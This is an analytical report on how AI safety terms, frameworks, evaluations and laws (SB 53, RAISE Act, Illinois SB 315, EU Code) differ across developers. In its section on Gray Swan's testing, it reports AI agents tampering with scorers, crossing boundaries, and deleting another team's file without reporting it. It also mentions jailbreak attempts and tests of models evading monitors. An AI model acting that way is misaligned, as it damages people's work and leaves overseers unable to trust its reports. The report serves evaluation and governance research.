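| Attribute | Anthropic's classifiers (2024 plan) | OpenAI's classifiers (2026 announcement) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it acts | Text of the prompt and answer | Activations inside the network |
| What triggers it | A prompt or answer that scores as dangerous | Signs of worrying activity |
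| Who or what responds | The system can stop the answer | Whoever receives the alert |
| How developers tested it | Needs test results | Needs test results |

Of the three designs, this one shows most directly why the classifiers aren't interchangeable. It can also give stage, actor and risk a column each, so readers can sort by whichever they need, whereas Saeri and colleagues had to choose one way to sort everything.

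Attributes take more work to record than a single label. Describing all 831 safeguards in the MIT database by four attributes would take 3,324 entries instead of 831. More attributes also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each attribute 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four for only about 66% of safeguards (0.9⁴).

The naming problem also affects the table's entries. One developer might use "real time" for a filter that acts before the user sees anything, and another might use it for an alert within half an hour. The table also leaves out, for example, Anthropic's exemption of some trusted users from its classifiers, which matters a great deal but fits none of the four attributes above.

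Even with these drawbacks, detailed records have one clear advantage because people can simplify them later. Someone with a table of attributes can produce a taxonomy by sorting on one column, and Scarfone and colleagues point out that anyone can turn typed links into plain pairs by deleting the types. Someone who starts with the simpler version has to reread the documents to add the detail.

### Is a standard taxonomy a good investment?

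Gekker and colleagues included a standard taxonomy in their July 2026 agenda for AI security because they expect even partial agreement on terms to improve coordination for a modest cost. They ranked projects by this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy scored 0.51, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a hub of security tools and guidance. It ranked tenth by score but is ninth in the published list because the agenda places a higher-scoring project, on auditing, in a separate list of the most important priorities. The taxonomy fell well short of that list, with an average importance of 15.2 on a scale from −10 to 100, while every project in the top ten for importance scored above 35. The case for it is therefore that it is cheap relative to its value, or that few people are working on it, not that it is among the most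 important things to do.

The score also depends heavily on one expert's rating. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The published average and standard deviations fit only one set of ratings: one expert gave the taxonomy a 5, five gave it a 4, two a 3 and two a 2. If the expert who chose 5 had chosen 4, the average would have fallen from 15.2 to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness from 0.51 to about 0.21, and the taxonomy would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their small panels make the scores sensitive to individual judgments.

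Most of the proposals don't involve merging terms. They include a glossary that lists competing definitions side by side, surveys of how people use terms, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. According to the proposal for the top-ranked hub, a consistent taxonomy could help but "is not required", because simple tags would let people find things. So search may improve without agreement on what the terms mean.

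The two classifiers illustrate their warning against standardizing too early. A taxonomy that divided monitoring into "input filters" and "output filters" in 2024 would have had no good place for OpenAI's activation classifiers in 2026. Someone applying it might have put them under "output filters", and readers would have missed the most important fact about them, which is that they read the model's internal activations.

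One reply is that a standard can be provisional, with dated versions and a record of the original terms. Conservativity tests could also catch some links that change what a developer's terms imply. But people may keep using a standard after its makers have replaced it, as some reviewers in health psychology have done with the 2013 list of behaviour change techniques. A stronger reply is that waiting has drawbacks too, because people who compare developers already treat some terms as equivalent, and nobody can check their choices without a published mapping.

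### What happened when nurses classified their work

A classification can make people's work more visible. Bowker, Star and Spasser's *Classifying Nursing Work* examines the Nursing Interventions Classification, which a team in Iowa developed. Nurses' work had been almost invisible in hospital records. Hospitals often destroyed nursing notes before other records and included the cost of nursing in the room price. The classification named and defined 336 interventions, from giving pain relief through the spine to helping patients cough, so that hospitals could record and compare what nurses did.

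The team wanted three things that turned out to conflict:

- **Comparability** means that a term refers to the same work in every hospital.
- **Visibility** means that work nobody had recorded gets a name. The classification even includes humour as an intervention.
- **Control** means that nurses keep enough freedom to use their own judgment.

Defining every step of an intervention would make hospitals easier to compare but leave nurses less room for judgment. Making their work visible helped nurses show its value, but also made it easier for managers to pick out "unskilled" tasks and give them to someone else. The Iowa team compromised by defining the interventions and leaving the activities within them fairly loose.

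In AI safety, making developers easier to compare can conflict with security and flexibility. A precise account of what triggers a filter would help outsiders compare developers, but it could help attackers avoid triggering it. Fixed lists of safeguards are easy to compare, but Anthropic abandoned its own for future models because it found them too rigid.

Some nurses objected to the classification itself. In a 1995 open letter, William Cody asked how the team could standardize "the language of nursing" by adopting that of only one school of thought. The team answered that its work didn't take sides among the older theories but moved beyond them. That answer is unlikely to satisfy anyone whose theory has been left behind, and it would be no more convincing in AI. A taxonomy that describes every safety policy by its capability thresholds favours companies that organize their policies that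 way over a company whose policy asks developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The comparison with nursing has limits. Nurses had little say over hospital records, and vague definitions gave them some protection from their managers, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can use vagueness to avoid public scrutiny. The nursing case is a good argument for letting engineers decide how to build a filter, but a much weaker one for letting a company leave unclear whether the filter blocks answers.

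Bowker and colleagues also point out that a claim to have lost nothing vital is largely impossible to check from inside a classification, because the records contain only what its categories allow. The entropy calculation has the same limitation. Computing H(S|T) requires the source terms, so the loss can't be measured once people discard them. Keeping the original wording solves that problem for safeguards that developers have written down, but not for practices that no document names, such as an engineer's habit of raising doubts before a launch. Those would be missing from both S and T.

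## What do comparisons between developers gain and lose from shared terms?

People who compare AI developers mostly use checklists, grades or tests, all of which need shared terms. A checklist's terms describe what a document contains, a grader's terms set the standard for a good document, and a tester's terms define what counts as a failure. These choices can change which developer ranks higher. In late 2025, Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in one assessment and far below it in another.

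### What a mark for "present" hides

METR's table from December 2025 records whether each of twelve safety frameworks contains nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
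| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Policy for updates | 12 | None |

METR's table shows that four companies' frameworks set no conditions for halting development. Without it, readers would have to read twelve documents to find this out. METR also quotes the passages on which it based each mark, so readers can check how much the mark means.

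The passages on capability thresholds vary widely. OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards" before it deploys a model that reaches High. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" without specifying them. Magic calls its levels "illustrative" and plans to develop detailed tests later, while xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". All five companies get the same mark, which shows that a framework has some kind of threshold but not that the company must do anything in particular when a model crosses it.

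When a comparison marks a developer as having "capability thresholds", those thresholds may not even concern capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds and that the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. METR still marks capability thresholds as present at xAI, based on a passage about "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures". Stelling and colleagues were apparently looking for defined levels of ability, while METR was looking for thresholds more generally.

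A missing mark can also mislead. NVIDIA has no mark for capability thresholds, but METR notes that the company sorts models into risk categories partly by what they can do. A slightly broader definition of capability thresholds might have included NVIDIA.

The count of twelve out of twelve companies includes deployment safeguards against any kind of threat, and the threats differ between companies. Those that METR lists for Cohere include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Biological weapons are on Anthropic's list but not on Cohere's. The count therefore doesn't show that all twelve companies have protections against bioweapons.

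### Grading the same twelve frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft each have all nine of METR's marks, so the checklist doesn't distinguish between them. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and these six scored between 18% (Microsoft) and 34% (Anthropic). Companies with more marks didn't always get higher grades. Magic has seven marks and scored 11%, while NVIDIA has five and scored 16%.

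The difference is especially clear for accountability. METR found it in every framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, asks whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, and a description of a scenario is enough to satisfy it. The raters then chose a score:

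- 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject
- 10% for a bare acknowledgement
- 25% for a partial treatment with few details
- 50% for a structured approach with important gaps
- 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete treatments

A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. The grades therefore reflect some of the differences between Meta's and xAI's thresholds that METR's marks leave out.

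Researchers can also use shared criteria to work out what a company could achieve by copying its competitors. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score any company earned on each criterion into a "peer ceiling".

| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
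| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The overall ceiling is the average of the four above it, and it is triple the overall median. This is good evidence that companies could promise much more than most of them do, because at least one competitor has already made each promise. But some promises are easier to copy than others. Anthropic scored 75% for its executive risk officer, and another company could create a similar post without changing the rest of its framework. A promise about what happens at a capability threshold is harder to copy, because the other company's threshold may cover different models.

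A company can score highly without having a good process or keeping its word. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could get a high score for defining thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They also graded xAI's framework at face value, though they mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after it had promised in the framework to share test results.

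### How the raters dealt with different wording

Stelling and colleagues used Campos and colleagues' terms as a common vocabulary for comparing frameworks. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of the level of risk, and a "key control indicator" is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Raters had to match parts of each framework to these terms. OpenAI's High level would presumably be a risk indicator, since crossing it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The control indicator is harder to identify, because "robust and effective" is not a measurable standard for safeguards.

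The raters had no mechanical rule for cases where a company's wording doesn't "map cleanly" onto a criterion, and they acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about them. One researcher gave the first scores for three groups of criteria, and another for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal".

This process probably removed many careless errors, but it didn't produce the two independent sets of scores needed to measure coder agreement. As with the coders of parish nurses' notes, agreement after discussion is also weak evidence of what another team would decide.

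Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Another team could grade a random sample without seeing the original scores and calculate a kappa to measure agreement within a few weeks.

Small disagreements can change the ranking of companies with similar scores. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the gap calculated from their scores on the four groups is about three quarters of a point. With 65 criteria, moving one company from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" on a criterion of average weight changes its total by about 0.4 points, so two such judgments could erase Meta's lead. A different view of what matters most could also change the order, since Google DeepMind would lead slightly if risk treatment counted double. Such disagreements are much less likely to change the order of Anthropic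 and Cohere, which scored 34% and 8%.

G42's third place also needs some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Even if the raters were fair, a framework written with help from people who already think in terms of the rating criteria is likely to use wording that fits those criteria.

### Why Meta and xAI change places

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies, rather than documents, on 37 indicators in six domains. Its evidence, which runs up to 3 June 2026, includes research papers, test results and the companies' survey answers, as well as their safety frameworks.

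Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts could weight the evidence as they saw fit, so under "Governance & Accountability" one might have cared most about whistleblower protection and another about who can veto a release. The shared heading means they graded the same subject, but not necessarily by the same standard.

The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades for its index confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely they agreed. It could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. The SaferAI study publishes its reasoning in full but has only one set of scores, so outsiders can't measure agreement there either.

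The table compares three developers across the assessments. The earlier index grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which appeared in the same month as METR's table.

| Assessment | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's marks, out of nine | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Stelling and colleagues, overall | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Index, December 2025, overall | C | D | D |
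| Index, December 2025, safety frameworks | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Index, July 2026, overall | C | D+ | F |
| Index, July 2026, safety frameworks | C | C- | D |
| Index, July 2026, current harms | C | D- | F |

Meta ties with Google DeepMind on the checklist, scores slightly higher in the SaferAI study and scores clearly lower in both editions of the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework goes into more detail about how a catastrophe might happen and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave room for discretion. The index also counts things outside the framework, such as published safety research.

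That explanation fits the overall grades well, but it fits the index's "Safety Frameworks" domain less well, because Google DeepMind was also well ahead there in December 2025. The domain has only four indicators, compared with 65 criteria in the SaferAI study, and the experts chose their own weights. So two assessments of "safety frameworks" made at about the same time can rank the same two companies in opposite orders, which a reader could not predict from the category's name alone.

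Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain covers more than published frameworks. In July 2026, the institute gave a D- in this domain to both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework. It attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. METR's table and the SaferAI study leave out the two companies because each covers only companies that have published a framework.

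Meta's rank also depends on the domain. It was fourth overall in July 2026, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which ranked lower overall, both got a C- on current harms, a better grade than Meta's. xAI was seventh overall but had the fifth-best grade for safety frameworks. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school and someone worried about models helping people make weapons could reasonably rank these companies differently.

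Ranks exaggerate some of the movement between editions. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but in December 2025 only 0.19 grade points separated the companies in fourth and eighth place. The institute had also increased the number of indicators in the current harms category from seven to nine. That change doesn't explain xAI's fall, since xAI got an F in that category both times. Its grades fell most in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D), so the decline was probably real, at least in the experts' judgment.

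Experts can also disagree with developers about what counts as a safeguard. Some panelists questioned the value of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and of monitoring a model's chain of thought, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has a category of safeguards called detection and intervention. A developer that invests heavily in monitoring would score higher with graders who accept the Forum's categories.

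### One test for every model

Giving different developers' models the same tests avoids much of the problem of translating between the developers' terms. If two companies' models face the same attack, it doesn't matter whether one company calls its protection "guardrails" and the other calls it "blocking safeguards". For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on models from many developers and keeps the items private so that nobody can train a model on them.

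*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
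| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the difference between OpenAI's and Google's models is too large for that. Comparing safety frameworks could not have revealed this larger difference. The results also show a weakness in comparing whole companies, since a single grade for Google would hide most of the variation among its models, which range from 8% to nearly 63%.

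Gray Swan still had to define cheating. According to Faisal, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

Many people would call the deletion reckless rather than dishonest. It also only loosely fits Gray Swan's name for the test, "Reward Hacking", which usually means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The shared definition holds every model to the same rule, but a high score doesn't show whether a model tends to deceive people or to damage their files, and a company deciding where to use an agent would want to know which. Averaging over scenarios also gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as a serious breach.

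A test also defines the unit of measurement. In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, 157,308 of about 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards succeeded (2.8%), but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once (26%). A developer that wants to know how often its filter fails might prefer the rate per attempt, while someone worried about a determined attacker should probably look at the rate per participant.

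Tests like these also measure all of a product's safeguards together. If an attack fails, the result doesn't show whether the model's training or a filter stopped it, so it can't show how well a stolen copy of the model would resist attack without the filter.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. The exchange removed one source of bias, because neither company was grading only its own work. But each still had its own idea of what to test for.

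OpenAI and Anthropic could accept the same results from OpenAI's hallucination tests and still disagree about whose models were more reliable. These tests check whether a model states something false as fact. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Claude did better if "reliable" means rarely saying anything false. The comparison is much less clear if it means giving the user a correct answer, because a refusal then counts as a failure too.

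### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A number with an exact mathematical definition might seem immune to such disputes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using one to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If a text has N tokens and the model gave each correct token a probability p, then:

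log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers also call this score "loss" and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Such a limit is appealing because it wouldn't depend on translating "High" at one company into "Critical" at another.

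OpenAI also published results for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A trend like this is useful even if nobody can compare it directly with another company's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the path within one family of models matters most at first.

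Comparing the numbers between companies is much harder, because the formula doesn't specify what text to use or how to divide it into tokens. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which competitors presumably can't use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p adds up to 120 for both. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 175, the first model scores 120/130 = 0.92, while the second scores 120/175 = 0.69 and falls within Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a text. Even OpenAI's own series may be affected, since Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures don't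 correct for a change in tokenization from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". His main objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

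| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against the proposal by Pachocki, who mentions "other measurements" without specifying them.

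According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argued that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. He added that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. The first objection applies to many measures once they become limits. For example, a company could deliberately fail the benchmarks behind a capability index. But a false benchmark score may be easier to expose than a manipulated loss, because outsiders can rerun the test on the finished model, whereas companies rarely release the pretrained version.

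The exchange stems from a disagreement about what "capability" refers to. Pachocki treats better prediction as the main source of new abilities, so he wants to measure it directly. Kaplan wants to measure what a model can do after training. Both measures are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about which of two models is more advanced.

Kaplan proposed three measures to use alongside loss: a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the numbers. These measures relate more directly than perplexity to the dangers people worry about, but they need more definitions. Companies would have to agree on which benchmarks belong in the score and which monitors a model has to evade. Research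 speed may be the hardest to define, since Anthropic has already had to clarify its own threshold for it.

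## How do the words in laws and codes shape developers' duties?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer's choice of words partly determines what it has to do. In California, a disagreement about what a framework means can now decide whether a developer has broken the law, whereas the same disagreement among raters leads at worst to an unfair grade. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice also write their own frameworks, but under stricter rules about what others must be able to check.

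### A duty in the developer's own words

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR. Those promises were voluntary, but since January 2026, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its thresholds, applies "mitigations" and protects unreleased model weights. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

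The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans and only required companies to explain what they do.

Suppose one developer promises to release a model only if its filters stop 95% of test attacks, and another promises "appropriate" filters. Both then release models whose filters stop 90%. The first has broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second probably hasn't, although its users get the same protection. A law that penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely.

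A company can also change its promise. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the version on its website may briefly differ from the one it is following.

OpenAI has already been in a dispute over one phrase. In February 2026, the watchdog Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released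 with the model.

If a clarification published on release day settles what a framework means, a developer can choose its interpretation after seeing the test results, although OpenAI presumably knows best what it meant. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so the Midas Project can't ask a court to decide.

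### What a regulator can check

A regulator can easily check that a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, but checking compliance is much harder when a key term has no public definition. For instance, an official couldn't tell from Google's framework whether the company was right that a model fell short of "severe scale" harm.

The definition might exist in an internal document. SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

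New York and Illinois have tried to require more of developers while keeping the design of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on amendments, including frameworks with "standardized criteria", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists the same ten subjects as California's law, so it mostly standardizes the headings. But developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California only requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's regulator can also issue rules and consider further publication requirements, which might let it require companies to define their terms.

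Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor, who can read unredacted documents, reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its framework. The audit helps with private terms, but the auditor still has to decide what a phrase like "in conjunction with" means, and another company's auditor might decide differently.

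SB 315 also requires developers to summarize their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Software could then collect every company's results in minutes, but it could also match results that aren't equivalent.

### Measurable tiers in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must define "systemic risk tiers" for at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached.

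The company then has to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also has to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities and attackers may get around safeguards. Companies like Anthropic that prefer general arguments to fixed lists for future models would still have to provide these descriptions.

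The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Regulators can also test whether a model has reached a measurable tier. For example, a company might set a tier at the point where novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices without it. Officials could then ask for the data or have somebody repeat the experiment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model.

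The Code still leaves much for companies to decide. Its glossary doesn't define "measurable", companies choose their own tiers, and they may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". For example, OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats doesn't specify how much help a model must give to reach it, so officials would have to decide whether the company's choice of test makes the tier measurable.

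Two measurable tiers may not be comparable either, because one company could count laboratory steps and another correct exam answers. The Code makes it easier to hold each company to its own scale, but it provides no way to convert one scale into another.

The public may also see less of a European framework than a Californian one. Signatories share their frameworks with the EU's AI Office, but METR (2026) notes that they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code is therefore better for a regulator checking one company, while SB 53 is more useful to outsiders comparing several.

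### The legal terms side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Systemic risk" |
| Definition | Risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving listed behaviour | As in California | As in California | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale |
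| Safeguards required | "Mitigations" that the developer chooses and describes | As in California, described "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 | "Appropriate" safety and security mitigations that keep the risk acceptable |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Definition | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception by a model against its developer | As in California | As in California | None in the glossary; the deadlines list kinds of harm |
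| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining, or having facts to believe, that it happened | On having facts to believe that it happened | On learning of the model's involvement |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

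All three states also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The EU's 3% limit on fines exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which matters far more to it than a single $1 million penalty.

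In the state laws, "catastrophic risk" covers only the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escape human control. A model that manipulated millions of voters would probably fall outside that definition, though it would be a "systemic risk" under the EU Code.

The state laws also exclude information, such as a recipe in a library, that the public can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable AI model). A recipe available only from a rival's chatbot still counts, so a company can't excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's. This is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI.

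The number of victims that makes a risk catastrophic is partly a matter of choice. The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analysed set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* applied the term "critical harm" to the death or serious injury of 100 people.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical, but small differences could matter. In all three states, giving a model to outsiders mainly for them to develop or evaluate doesn't count as "deployment". Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. A company that lends a new model to a university for general research might therefore have to publish a transparency report in California but not in Illinois.

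### A theft of model weights

Suppose attackers copy the weights of a developer's best model. The company finds out on 3 March, and nobody knows of any harm.

| Text | Is the theft reportable? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act, before amendment | Probably | 6 March |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | None |
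| EU Code | Probably | 8 March |

Under the three state laws, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Read literally, then, the laws wouldn't require a report even if the thieves announced that they planned to attack a hospital.

If someone used the stolen model to injure a person in June, the company would then have to report the theft. But it would first have to learn that its model was involved, and it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computers. The people most able to connect the two events, such as police investigating the injury, might not know about the theft.

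New York's original definition was wider. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that companies would have had to report a "safety incident", meaning critical harm or an event suggesting that the model could cause it. Unauthorized access to model weights was one example. When legislators aligned the law with California's, they adopted "critical safety incident", which requires death or injury. The change simplified compliance but removed the one state rule that would probably have revealed the theft.

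SB 53 has two definitions of "critical safety incident". The one for whistleblowers also includes thefts that cause damage to property or loss of property. The theft of model weights might itself count as a loss of property, since the law elsewhere defines property to include intangible property. But this definition creates no duty to report the theft. It mainly affects which employees the law protects, because a "covered employee" is someone responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. A lawyer who relied on the broader definition could wrongly advise a company that it must report the theft.

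The EU Code's five-day deadline probably covers the theft of a model's weights, though the text is less clear than the table suggests. The deadline applies when a model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, and a model that is stolen did not cause the breach. But the glossary defines exfiltration of weights as access or transfer by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", so the drafters evidently had outside thieves in mind. The Code also tells signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

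A company could still argue that a theft without harm isn't "serious". Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. If the argument succeeded, the theft might be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company then wouldn't have to report it within five days, but it might have to update the model's risk report, which goes to the AI Office.

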